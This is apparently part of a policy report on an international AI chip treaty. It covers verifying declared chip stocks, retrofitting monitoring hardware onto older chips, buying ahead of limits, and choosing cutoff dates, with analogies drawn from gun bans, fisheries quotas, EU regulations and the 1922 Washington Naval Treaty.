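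These extremes assume that every error goes in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares. With each estimate at the midpoint of its range, the gap is about 0.85 million, give or take 0.67 million. Some chips are therefore probably missing from the declaration, but the government may not have hidden them. A company may have failed to report a cluster, and sets of 16 H100e or fewer could legally be left out under Article V.

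The same percentage error also matters more as the stock grows. A 3% uncertainty on 50 million H100e is 1.5 million H100e, more than Country B's entire stock.

Serial numbers would make the gap much more useful. Inspectors could take the list of chips shipped to A, cross off those on its register and those with destruction certificates, and ask the last known buyer of each remaining chip what happened to it. Some buyers will have gone out of business or kept poor records, and others will lie, but inspectors would at least have names and addresses to investigate. They would also need the right to visit sites A had not declared, which North Korea refused nuclear inspectors in 1993.

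### Older chips without built-in security

Inspectors can count chips of any age, but many older chips lack the security features needed to check remotely where they are or what they are computing. One such feature, confidential computing, can let an outsider confirm which code a chip is running without seeing the data. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia offers it on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell generation. The Hopper version is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so even fairly recent chips may need extra protection against a government that has them in its own buildings.

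Harack and colleagues favour putting much of the checking equipment outside the chip. Inspectors would seal a group of chips in an enclosure and use trusted hardware at its boundary to monitor the traffic. This also works for older chips. They think engineers could design, build and deploy some off-chip mechanisms after several months of focused work, whereas new on-chip features would take at least a few years to spread through the stock. They also say that the network-monitoring version needs more research and that its cost at scale is unknown. Repairs would be awkward because an inspector might have to be present whenever an operator opened an enclosure.

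Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar device, a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip. It could show roughly where the chip is by how quickly it answers signals from servers in known places. A more elaborate version could record what is in the chip's memory and destroy the chip if someone tampers with the enclosure. They think engineers could design and test such a device in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. But they warn that someone who extracted the secret key used to report a chip's location could fake that location, and that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. Physical inspections and security cameras could start immediately.

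The later MIRI draft gives a more cautious timeline. Scher and colleagues expect robust mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, and retrofitting chips that authorities already track to take another one to two years. All three works describe retrofitting as feasible, but they are not fully independent because Aaron Scher is an author of each, and nobody has yet tried it on a national stock of chips.

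A retrofit that takes three to seven years would arrive too late for much of the legacy stock. If chips last four years, as assumed earlier, more than a third of the old capacity would be gone after three years and all of it after four. Unless owners kept legacy chips running much longer than they do now, the realistic options for most of them would be human inspectors or fairly simple off-chip equipment.

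The treaty determines what happens to a chip that nobody can verify. Harack and colleagues describe the option of covering only the newest chips at first, which would be much easier to carry out but would initially leave a good deal of AI work ungoverned. *Article VII*, a version of the MIRI draft's rules on chip use, allows retrofitted mechanisms, but if the available methods can't give enough assurance, owners must switch the hardware off and inspectors must regularly confirm that it is still off. A cluster of A100s could therefore escape oversight under the first approach, while under the second it could count toward the national stock but not be allowed to run.

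## Buying ahead of a limit

Front-running means acquiring, moving or relabelling assets before a limit applies in order to get better treatment under it. The Soviet Union did this by moving tanks beyond the Urals before it signed the CFE treaty. With AI chips, the temptation would usually be to buy, because if a treaty exempts old stock or freezes holdings, each chip that arrives before the cutoff date lets its owner hold more afterwards. Nobody has yet negotiated such a treaty, but Chinese technology companies have several times expected the United States to cut off their supply of Nvidia chips. American gun makers also had months of warning before a 1994 ban that exempted existing weapons.

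### When early buying pays

A party gains by buying a chip early if *v* + *pE* > *c*. Here *c* is the chip's price, *v* is its value in use, *p* is the chance that the limit arrives, and *E* is the value of the entitlement that the purchase creates.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and would do $28,000 worth of useful work for the buyer. With no limit in prospect, the buyer would lose $2,000 and so wouldn't buy. Now suppose that a treaty would treat the chip as old stock, and that the right to hold that extra capacity would be worth $20,000. If *p* is the probability that the limit takes effect, buying is profitable on average when 20,000*p* exceeds 2,000, or when *p* exceeds 0.1. Even a limit with nearly a 90% chance of failing could therefore set off a rush to buy chips.

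The general threshold is (*c* − *v*)/*E*. If the chip were worth only $20,000 in use, *p* would have to exceed 0.5. If it were worth more than $30,000, the company would buy it anyway, and the purchase would not be front-running even if made the week before a limit. Front-running is hard to identify from sales figures because a boom in demand and fear of a limit both increase orders.

*E* depends on the treaty. An *E* of $20,000 under full exemption would fall to about $10,000 if legacy chips counted at half, and the threshold would rise to 0.2. If legacy chips counted in full, the purchase would create no entitlement. *E* is also close to zero if the country never expects to reach its ceiling or if negotiators set a cutoff date that has already passed.

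The formula leaves out timing. A chip that lasts four years has used up half its life by the cutoff if its owner buys it two years earlier. Buyers would therefore prefer to wait until shortly before the cutoff, but if they all wait, there won't be enough chips for everyone.

### Rivals and long negotiations

If, before a freeze, Country A takes delivery of the 4 million H100e it has on order and Country B buys nothing, the gap between them grows from 9 million to 13 million, and the treaty then preserves it. If B's government worries about the gap, it will put a higher value on each chip it can still add. If *E* rises from $20,000 to $40,000, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. B may also read A's purchases as a sign that A expects a limit, which raises B's estimate of *p*. But if A's buying pushes the price up by $2,000, B's threshold rises from 10% to 20%, which weakens its reason to buy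 early.

Such a race could be wasteful. Suppose a treaty caps the combined stock of countries A and B at 11 million H100e and divides it in proportion to their baselines. If A increases its stock from 10 million to 14 million H100e and B stays at 1 million, B's limit falls from 1 million to about 730,000. B can restore its share by buying 400,000. At $30,000 each, the two countries would have spent $132 billion on 4.4 million H100e and would have the same limits as if neither had bought any. They would also have to retire 4.4 million H100e to meet the cap.

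A long negotiation makes buying ahead of a limit a bigger problem. If a limit comes a few weeks after anyone first expects it, buyers can only compete for chips that already exist, so the rush mostly changes who owns them. Over two years, chipmakers can expand production to meet the extra demand. Buyers also learn more about the likely terms, so they can buy whatever the treaty will reward. A country that is building up faster than its rivals also has a reason to prolong the talks.

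### A800 and H800 orders in 2023

The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that complied with the rules, the A800 and later the H800. Chinese companies raced to order both, according to World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*, which reposts a Wall Street Journal article.

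By August 2023 the buyers feared that the US would restrict these chips too. *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) relayed a Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia processors for 2024. Since the A800 is an A100 with slower connections between chips, 100,000 of them come to roughly 32,000 H100e.

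Data Center Dynamics called this stockpiling, but Nvidia said that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead. Chinese companies had also launched dozens of language models that year, most of them trained on Nvidia chips, and chips were scarce. The reports don't estimate what the four companies would have ordered if they hadn't feared new rules, so we can't tell how much of the $5 billion was due to that fear. Qian cites experts who said that new export controls generally spare confirmed orders. If buyers believed this, they could protect themselves by placing an order, without waiting for delivery.

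On 17 October 2023 the US announced export rules that covered Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips and would take effect in mid-November. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and planned to ship some of its 2024 orders during the 30-day grace period. On 23 October, according to TechNode (2023), the US government told Nvidia to stop these shipments immediately. More than $5 billion of orders for 2024 now needed export licences.

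The planned shipments are better evidence of front-running than the August orders. Nvidia wanted to move deliveries from 2024 into the few weeks before the rules began, and ordinary growth in demand wouldn't explain that timing. The planned shipments also show that sellers can front-run, not just buyers.

Weeks before the announcement, some Chinese companies talked to Nvidia about buying more of its L40S, a chip less suited to training, because they expected to lose access to the A800 and H800. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations* describes these purchases as a safeguard. The new rules also covered the L40S.

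### The H20 rush in early 2025

Nvidia launched its next chip for China, the H20, in the first half of 2024. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimated that the company shipped about 1 million H20s that year for around $12 billion, or $12,000 each. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 150,000 H100e.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for the possibility that the US would restrict the H20 too. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, republished from Nikkei Asia, they asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source put these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, put orders by Chinese companies in the first three months of 2025 at no less than $16 billion and said they came ahead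 of a potential US ban.

The US told Nvidia on 9 April that it would need a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, before the licence requirement, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*. Together these come to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in reported orders. On that rough comparison, the companies received less than a third of what they wanted. At $12,000 each, the $4.6 billion bought about 380,000 chips, or 57,000 H100e, slightly more than Country C's entire stock.

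Many companies also wanted chips to run the cheap, capable models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released. In February Tencent began adding DeepSeek to WeChat, its main app, and smaller firms in healthcare and education were also buying servers for it. Reuters had attributed the surge in H20 orders to this demand, according to techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025), which also relayed the $16 billion figure.

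Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks, roughly twice the average rate for 2024. That could be ordinary growth, because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The orders look more unusual, since they totaled $16 billion, more than five times the average quarterly sales of 2024. But some of them may still have been for DeepSeek, and buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

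Testimony from the industry is the best evidence that fear of a ban contributed to the orders. An anonymous executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia, "Every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance," but gave no quantities. In the formula, DeepSeek raised *v* and talk of a ban raised *p*, and we can't tell from a count of orders how much each contributed.

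The number of chips sitting unused in warehouses could help show whether buyers had bought ahead, but none of the companies disclosed it. Later purchases could also help, since they should fall below their normal level if buyers had only bought earlier. But the licence rule stopped the sales anyway, so a drop could not be attributed to early buying.

### Proposed chip rules in 2025 and 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was closer to a cap. It divided countries into three groups and let each country in the middle group import a total of 49,901 H100e through 2027, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. That would roughly double Country C's stock. Purchases of up to 1,699 H100e did not count toward the total, so thirty buyers at that size could together import as much as the national allocation.

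The rule had a compliance window between its publication and the date when companies had to follow it. Chips that arrived during the window would presumably have been extra. CSIS expected governments in the middle group to get whatever chips they could in the near term and to use up their allocations, which were first come, first served. CSIS gave no figures for actual purchases during the window.

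The Trump administration abandoned the rule within months, though CSIS had also thought it would probably keep the rule and expand it. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August 2026 that the rule was still formally in effect but the Commerce Department had said it would not enforce it. Any country that rushed to buy chips it wouldn't otherwise have wanted would have lost *c* − *v* on each.

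Two more proposals followed in 2026. In March, Reuters saw a draft that would require licences for chip exports almost everywhere, with stricter conditions for larger installations. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that a foreign firm that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government, and one that wanted 200,000 or more might need its country to invest in American data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department dropped the plan a little over a week after confirming it. That was too little time for a rush of buying to show up in deliveries.

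In August 2026 the administration was considering a rule against Chinese companies using AI servers in Thailand and Singapore. Chinese companies that expected the rule would have a reason to sign long rental contracts before it took effect, and those contracts wouldn't appear in chip sales figures. Neither outlet reported early buying in response to the 2026 proposals.

### The 1994 assault weapons ban

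The evidence from guns is better because researchers could compare the banned models with similar ones that stayed legal. For ten years from 13 September 1994, the United States banned making, transferring or possessing certain semiautomatic guns with military-style features, known as assault weapons. It also banned magazines that held more than ten rounds. The law exempted every weapon and magazine made before that day, including about 1.5 million assault weapons in private hands. Congress had debated the ban in public, so manufacturers and buyers knew it might pass.

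In *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, an evaluation for the Justice Department, Roth and Koper (1999) estimated that output of five groups of assault weapons and their legal substitutes rose from an average of 91,000 a year in 1989–1993 to about 204,000 in 1994. The extra 113,000 guns were more than a year's normal production and about 7.5% of the stock already in private hands. Over the same period, output of two brands of pistol that the law did not ban fell by 35%.

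That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because production of assault weapons had been rising for several years before 1994. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) gives figures over a longer period. The table shows percentage changes between two-year periods. For the years after the ban, the assault weapon rows cover legal versions of the same guns.

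| American production | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault pistols | +69% | −80% | −35% |
| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |
| Assault rifles | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |

Handguns in general boomed and slumped at around the same time. Koper and colleagues link this to crime rates and to the debate over the Brady Act, which introduced background checks for gun buyers, so the coming ban can explain only part of the rise in assault pistols. The pattern is clearer for rifles. Before the ban, output of assault rifles grew almost four times as fast as output of all rifles, then halved while total rifle production kept growing. Front-running should produce this kind of rise and fall, but the researchers call their analysis largely descriptive and warn against firm causal claims.

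Roth and Koper found that prices for AR-15 rifles at least doubled in the year before the ban and fell back to near their 1992 level once it took effect. The later study used annual averages from a price guide, which smooth out short peaks. In it, assault rifle prices rose 16% in 1994 and another 13% in 1995, then returned to their earlier level in 1996. Average assault pistol prices hardly changed from year to year, though the earlier study had found a rise of about 47% for one make just before the ban.

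Dealers and collectors expected the exempted guns to become valuable, but they overestimated *E*. Manufacturers made so many before the deadline that supply met demand through the late 1990s, and anyone who bought at the peak lost money. The magazines may have been a better investment. Gun industry leaders told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that many manufacturers had increased magazine output ahead of the ban, so supplies were plentiful in its early years. But a critic of the ban quoted in the same article said the ban had eventually quadrupled the price of magazines.

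A rush to buy chips could also reduce the value of the entitlement, because a larger exempt stock makes computing power less scarce. This may not happen, though, because demand for AI chips has been growing much faster than demand for rifles did, and chips wear out in a few years.

Gun makers also redesigned their rifles. Removing a few military-style features was enough to make a rifle legal, and by 1999 companies were making more of these legal AR-15-type rifles than they had made of the assault rifle versions in 1994. Nvidia did much the same with the A800 and the H20. If a treaty defines AI chips by a performance threshold, its drafters should expect companies to make chips that fall just below it.

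### Why a treaty could set off a bigger rush

An export control cuts off one side's future supply. A Chinese company that bought an H20 before the control took effect got a chip it might not be able to replace, but no legal right to anything more. Its advantage lasted only as long as the chip worked and the control stayed in place, and controls can change. In December 2025 the US agreed to let China buy Nvidia's second-most advanced chips, although security requirements were still holding up shipments in March 2026.

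A treaty cap may also give the buyer of a chip a lasting right to hold one. Suppose the right to hold one more H100e is worth $5,000 a year. If the right ends with the chip after four years, it is worth $20,000, ignoring interest. If the holder may keep replacing the chip for the life of a 20-year treaty, the right is worth $100,000, and the threshold for buying early falls from 10% to 2%. Once *p* passed 30%, buying a chip would be profitable even if the holder never switched it on. Discounting future years would make these numbers less extreme, but the longer right would still be worth much more. The gun ban provides no evidence on this point, because it exempted individual weapons and gave their owners no right to replace them.

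A treaty would also give more parties a reason to rush than export controls did. American companies had no need to stockpile when the US restricted exports to China, and the US government could end a grace period within a week because it wasn't the one buying. Under a treaty, every party that expects the cap to bind would want more chips, and the governments able to end a grace period might be buying chips themselves. The export control cases could therefore understate the rush before a treaty that rewards large holdings. But they could overstate the rush before a treaty with full counting, because buyers would gain no entitlement and countries below the cap could still buy later.

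A country could also stock up on what it needs to make chips, such as chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. If it fears export controls on these, it has the same reason to buy early as a country that fears losing access to chips. Under a stock limit, stored memory would not add to the chips a country could keep unless the treaty counted unfinished chips as existing stock, but it could help a manufacturer finish more chips before the cutoff date. Equipment would stay useful for longer, because a country allowed to replace its old chips would need a supply of new ones.

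## Choosing the date that separates old stock from new

A treaty that treats chips already owned differently from new ones needs a cutoff date. An earlier date gives buyers less time to stock up ahead of the limit, but it makes holdings harder to document and can catch more buyers who had no idea that a limit was coming.

### Five possible dates

Suppose Country A holds 10 million H100e on the day it signs, and its stock grows 2.5-fold every year. The governments announced the talks a year before signing, and the treaty enters into force a year after. The table shows how much of A's stock would count as old under each cutoff date, ignoring retired chips and any extra chips bought because of the treaty.

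| Cutoff date | A's old stock (millions of H100e) | Records of holdings on that date | Public warning before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the talks became public | 1.6 | Past sales and company accounts | None |
| Day the talks are announced | 4 | Sales records and any inventory taken that day | None |
| Signature | 10 | Declarations exchanged at signature | One year |
| Entry into force | 25 | Declarations that inspectors can soon check | Two years |
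| A year after entry into force | 62.5 | A working chip register | Three years |

With the earliest date, 60% of the chips A owned when the talks were announced would count as new, even though their buyers had no warning. Who gains from an early date depends on how the treaty treats old chips. If it exempts them from a common cap, an early date helps latecomers, because A can keep fewer chips above the cap. Under a freeze, an early date helps countries that already had most of their chips by then and have bought few since. Companies can't rush to buy chips before a date that has already passed, but governments know about talks before the public does and could choose a date that suits their own purchases.

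The date when talks became public may also be unclear. A company that bought chips a month after the United States and China announced their AI dialogue, which did not mention chips, could reasonably say it had no notice of a cap.

If governments set the cutoff at the day they announce the talks, and say so in the announcement, everyone who buys afterwards has been warned. If they leave the date open, buyers may guess that it will be the day of signature or later, and stock up. Companies could take an inventory on the day of the announcement, and governments could deposit sealed copies to be opened if they reach an agreement.

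A cutoff at signature favours buyers who have money and good access to suppliers. It is fair to late buyers in that they knew about the talks, but less fair to buyers who held back because of the talks. It also leaves time for last-minute moves like the Soviet Union's before it signed the CFE treaty.

A cutoff at entry into force gives countries more time to add to their stock, because they have to ratify the treaty first. If the treaty can't start without a particular country, that country can build up its stock and ratify afterwards. The European Union's methane regulation uses its date of entry into force, 4 August 2024, as a cutoff. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*, importers of oil, gas and coal must show that supply contracts concluded or renewed since that date cover only fuel monitored to equivalent standards.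 They would have until May 2030 to do so under a deal that the European Parliament approved in November 2026 and the Council still has to endorse. Renewing an old contract brings it under the requirement. Similarly, favourable treatment could end when a chip owned before the cutoff is replaced.

A latecomer such as Country C might prefer an even later date, to have time to buy chips before a freeze, but Country A could buy far more in the same year. The main advantage of a later date is that inspectors could compare holdings with a register that is already running.

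Inspectors could also count chips at entry into force and subtract those that arrived after the cutoff. The earlier the cutoff, the less certain the baseline would be. Suppose they count A's 25 million H100e exactly and know later arrivals to within 3%. For a cutoff at signature, they would subtract 15 million, leaving a baseline of 10 million with an uncertainty of 4.5%. The uncertainty would be 16% for a cutoff on the day the talks were announced, and 44% for the year before that. Serial numbers with delivery dates would reduce these errors if the sellers had kept those records.

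### A control date for Pacific whiting

American fishery regulators face a similar problem when they plan to give each boat or company a quota based on its past catches. Fishermen who hear about the plan have a reason to catch more before it begins. To discourage this, regulators publish a control date and warn that catches after it might not count.

Before quotas, permit holders in the Pacific whiting fishery off Washington, Oregon and California raced to catch as much as they could before the fleet reached the annual limit. The regional fishery council began planning a quota system in 2003, and in January 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency in charge, published a control date of 6 November 2003. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2016) writes in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, the appeals court ruling on the system, that planning took more than five years. The quotas began in January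 2011, and the agency based them on catches up to 2003 for fishing boats and on fish processed up to 2004 for plants on shore.

Companies that had expanded since then sued. In December 2011 a district court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why it used two different end dates, and the court later told the agency to reconsider. The council looked at periods ending in 2007 and 2010 but recommended keeping the original ones. The agency agreed in 2013, and the appeals court upheld its decision in August 2016, more than 12 years after the agency published the control date.

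The agency gave two main reasons for keeping the date. If regulators often announced control dates and then abandoned them, each new announcement would encourage fishermen to catch more. A later date would also reward people who had fished speculatively at the expense of those who had taken the warning seriously. The Environmental Defense Fund, a conservation group that supported the agency in court, said in *Ninth Circuit Court Rules in Favor of Sustainable Fisheries Management* that a defeat could have weakened control dates across the country.

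Shore plants got the extra year partly because they had received less warning. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Trawl Rationalization Program* (2013) explains that it wasn't clear until 2005 that the control date might apply to these plants, and that some owners had invested before the announcement but only began processing fish in 2003 or 2004.

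The date held up legally, but it did not stop everyone from expanding. The companies that sued had been much more active just before 2010 than in the years that counted. Others told the agency that they had retired boats after the announcement instead of upgrading them. The agency admitted that it could not separate speculation from ordinary growth, so there is no good estimate of how much speculative fishing the date discouraged.

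The companies also objected that 34 permits received quota although nobody had used them to fish for whiting since 2003. One company called this a "windfall", according to Courthouse News. The agency replied that many of the owners had fished with other permits or in other fisheries, and that only about 1.5% of the quota based on past catches went to owners who had left whiting fishing altogether.

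Old dates did limited damage in the whiting fishery because most of the companies had been fishing for years. Extending the period to 2010 would have moved only 17% of the quota among boats that delivered to shore. Even for fish, though, the same appeals court had said in an earlier case about halibut and sablefish that ignoring catches after 1990 in a 1993 rule "pushed the limits of reasonableness". An old date would exclude far more chips. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a cutoff three years before a treaty starts would exclude 94% of the chips that exist at the start, and a seven-year gap like the one for whiting would exclude almost all of them. Negotiations after a control date for chips would therefore need to be fairly quick, or the exemption for old chips would cover hardly any.

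Buyers would also have to believe that negotiators will stick to the control date. The earlier buyer risks losing $2,000 on a chip for the chance of a $20,000 entitlement. If the limit has a 50% chance of taking effect, buying still pays on average unless there is at least an 80% chance that the date will be kept.

### The EU's deforestation cutoff

The EU's deforestation regulation uses a cutoff date earlier than the law itself. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy, wood and rubber, and products made from them. Companies may sell these in the EU only if they come from land not deforested since 31 December 2020, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation*. The European Commission proposed the law on 17 November 2021, as European Sources Online records, and it entered into force in June 2023. The restriction therefore applies to goods from land deforested in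 early 2021, months before the proposal was published.

Companies originally had to comply with the EU Deforestation Regulation from 30 December 2024. The EU has postponed this twice, and the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* gives the current dates as 30 December 2026 for large operators and 30 June 2027 for individuals and for micro and small enterprises. The earlier date also applies to medium-sized companies and small timber firms, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. Condon (2026) reported in September 2026 that a third delay looked unlikely, in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*.

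Both postponements moved the compliance dates but left the cutoff at the end of 2020. If the cutoff had moved too, each delay would have let in products from more newly cleared land. A chip treaty could also keep the two dates separate, so that slow ratification would not increase the number of chips that count as old stock.

Even so, the records have been a problem. Companies have to give the coordinates of every plot where a product was grown, and many Kenyan coffee farmers are struggling to meet the requirements, according to The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year*. The EU also delayed the law because its computer system wasn't ready for the amount of data. Still, once a farmer has mapped a plot, anyone can check old satellite images to see whether it was forest in 2020, whereas no such archive exists for the chips inside a data centre.

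The EU also has more power over late movers than treaty negotiators would, because it can block imports from farmers who object to its cutoff. A country that dislikes a treaty's cutoff can refuse to sign.

### Averaging over several years

A treaty could instead set each party's baseline at its average holdings over several years. If the average uses *n* yearly counts, a chip that appears only in the last count adds 1/*n* of its capacity to the baseline.

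Suppose Country B had 1 million H100e at the end of each of the first two years and doubled its stock to 2 million during the third. Its three-year average is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33 million. Country D, also invented, ends with 2 million too, but its stock grew 2.5-fold every year because its companies needed the chips. It had 0.32 million at the end of the first year and 0.8 million at the end of the second, so its average is only 1.04 million.

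| Baseline, in millions of H100e | Country B | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Single date at the end of year three | 2 | 2 |
| Three-year average | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Cutoff backdated by one year | 1 | 0.8 |

Averaging removes two thirds of what B gained from its surge. But D loses even more, although it wasn't trying to influence the treaty, because the formula depends only on yearly totals, not on why a country added chips. Under a freeze, D would have to retire nearly half its chips. The loss would matter less if the treaty used baselines only to divide a total between countries. If every country had grown at the same rate, the shares would be the same as under a single date. Otherwise, only countries that had grown faster than the others would lose.

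Averaging past years gives a better baseline for fish catches than for chip holdings. Catches are counted per year, so a ten-year record gives a fair idea of how much a boat normally takes. Chip holdings are a stock built up over time, and an average over several years understates current holdings because it includes times when the whole industry was much smaller. A fixed base year has the same weakness when growth is fast, though the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used one for its first limits.

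Averaging also weakens the incentive to buy late. In the buyer's calculation, a chip counted in only one of three years brings a third of the $20,000 entitlement, so buying is worthwhile only if the chance of a limit exceeds 30%, up from 10%. A buyer who starts early enough to be counted in all three years still gets the full amount, so long negotiations could make the rush start earlier, unless the averaging period ended before the talks were announced. An average also requires reliable counts for three dates, two of which are likely to be in the past.

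### The case against backdating

Backdating is hardest to defend when buyers relied on the law as it stood. If a freeze set its cutoff a year before B's surge, B would have to retire 1 million H100e. B's companies would have bought those chips legally for $30 billion, at $30,000 each, and some companies would still owe money on them.

A second difficulty is that companies that did not expect a treaty had no reason to keep an inventory for the chosen date. B could also refuse to join. The United States failed to get the CFE baseline moved back by even a couple of months. A treaty can backdate its cutoff, but the countries that lose from the earlier date have to accept it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 with a cutoff of 1 January 1967.

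Supporters of control dates reply that public notice removes the surprise. The fisheries service told companies that had expanded after 2003 that they had known those years might not count. If governments named a cutoff when they announced chip talks, B's companies could decide whether to risk buying chips that might not count, and they would know which records to keep. This is a good answer for purchases made after the announcement but not for earlier ones, so the day of the announcement is much easier to defend than any earlier date.

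Even with notice of the date, B's government could let its companies keep buying chips and refuse to sign without a later date. A joint announcement would make that more awkward, because B would have to go back on a date it had publicly accepted. But a country already planning a large expansion would foresee the disadvantage, and might agree to talks only if the announcement left the date open.

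## Assets ordered or under construction when a limit is agreed

Some chips will be on order or half made on any cutoff date a treaty uses. Country A, the largest of the invented countries, has 4 million H100e on order. Country B has 1 million on order, as much as it already owns.

In 1921, five naval powers negotiating limits on warships had to deal with ships already ordered or under construction. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed on 6 February 1922, limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Capital ships took years to build, and the United States, Britain and Japan had all begun spending money on new ones.

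### Existing strength

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing an immediate stop to building capital ships. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) lists what each country would give up. The United States would scrap 15 unfinished capital ships, on which it had already spent over $330 million. Some were 60% to over 80% complete. Britain would cancel four ships that it had partly paid for but not begun to build. Japan would scrap seven: one already launched, four under construction and two for which it had only gathered materials. All three would also scrap many older ships, and nobody would build another capital ship for at least ten years.

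Hughes also needed a ratio between the fleets. He based it on "existing strength", which included the work already done on unfinished ships. The Australian Press Association understood this to mean that a half-built ship counted as half. On that rule, a 40,000-ton battlecruiser that was 60% complete would add 24,000 tons to its owner's strength. Hughes still intended the owners to scrap all their unfinished ships.

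This way of counting favored the United States, whose 15 unfinished ships would have come to 618,000 tons. By the tonnages in the proposal and the treaty, Japan's finished ships came to about 65% of the American total. With unfinished ships included, Japan's share was nearer 50% than 60%, as Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). He therefore thought his offer of 60% was generous. Press reports quoted Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, as wanting slightly more.

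Either count is defensible. An 80% complete battleship can't fight, so leaving it out gives a better picture of the fleets on the day. But its owner could finish it within a year or so if the talks failed, and Hughes was offering to give up that option.

### The bargain over Mutsu

Hughes's plan listed the Japanese battleship Mutsu as launched but unfinished, so Japan would have to scrap it. According to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*, Japanese newspapers objected that the ship was already in commission and deserved the same treatment as the newest finished American battleship, which Hughes proposed to keep. Japan had commissioned Mutsu on 24 October, 19 days before Hughes presented the plan. Hansard (1921) has a British estimate from that February that Mutsu would be completed in the middle of the year. If that estimate was right, the ship was late, and Japan had not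 rushed it to beat the conference, despite the suspicious date.

In December Japan accepted the 60% ratio, and Kato asked to keep Mutsu because of intense public feeling about the ship. The Australian Press Association reported that the British delegate Arthur Balfour agreed, provided that the ratio stayed the same and Japan scrapped older tonnage to compensate. Japan gave up Settsu, an older battleship that Hughes's list had let it keep.

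The swap changed Japan's total tonnage little, but it gave Japan a second battleship designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Hughes said the difference in efficiency was considerable, according to the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*. So the United States could finish two of its own battleships in exchange for scrapping two older ones. Britain, which had only one comparable ship, could build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each and would scrap four older ones when the new ships were ready.

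*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists the final capital ship tonnage after these changes as 525,850 for the United States, 558,950 for Britain and 301,320 for Japan. Later replacements would bring the three to 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000. As a result of Japan's request to keep one ship, five new ships totaling about 169,000 tons replaced seven old ones.

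The completion percentages were also unreliable. The official statement on the bargain said that two American battleships, Colorado and Washington, were about 90% complete, but Washington is usually listed as about 76% complete when work stopped two months later. The United States finished West Virginia instead and sank Washington as a target in 1924. Measuring completion by money spent, hours worked or steel in place can give different percentages for the same ship, and a party that gets credit for unfinished work will prefer the highest.

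A chip treaty could run into the same difficulties. If Country A is allowed to install chips because its order is nearly finished, Country B will want something in return, but may have no nearly finished order of its own. Tonnage was also a poor measure of a ship's quality, though H100e would be a better measure for chips.

### Battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers

Article IX of the treaty let each country save some of the money already spent by converting hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers. Each country could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the usual maximum was 27,000. These carriers counted toward separate limits on total carrier tonnage, which were 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. Hughes had originally proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and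 Britain and 48,000 for Japan.

The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. Counted at 33,000 tons each, they used nearly half of the American carrier allowance. Each actually displaced about 36,000 tons, and the US Navy justified the excess with a clause that let countries add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to existing ships. Japan chose to convert the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi. The earthquake of September 1923 wrecked Amagi's hull before the conversion was finished, so Japan converted the battleship Kaga instead.

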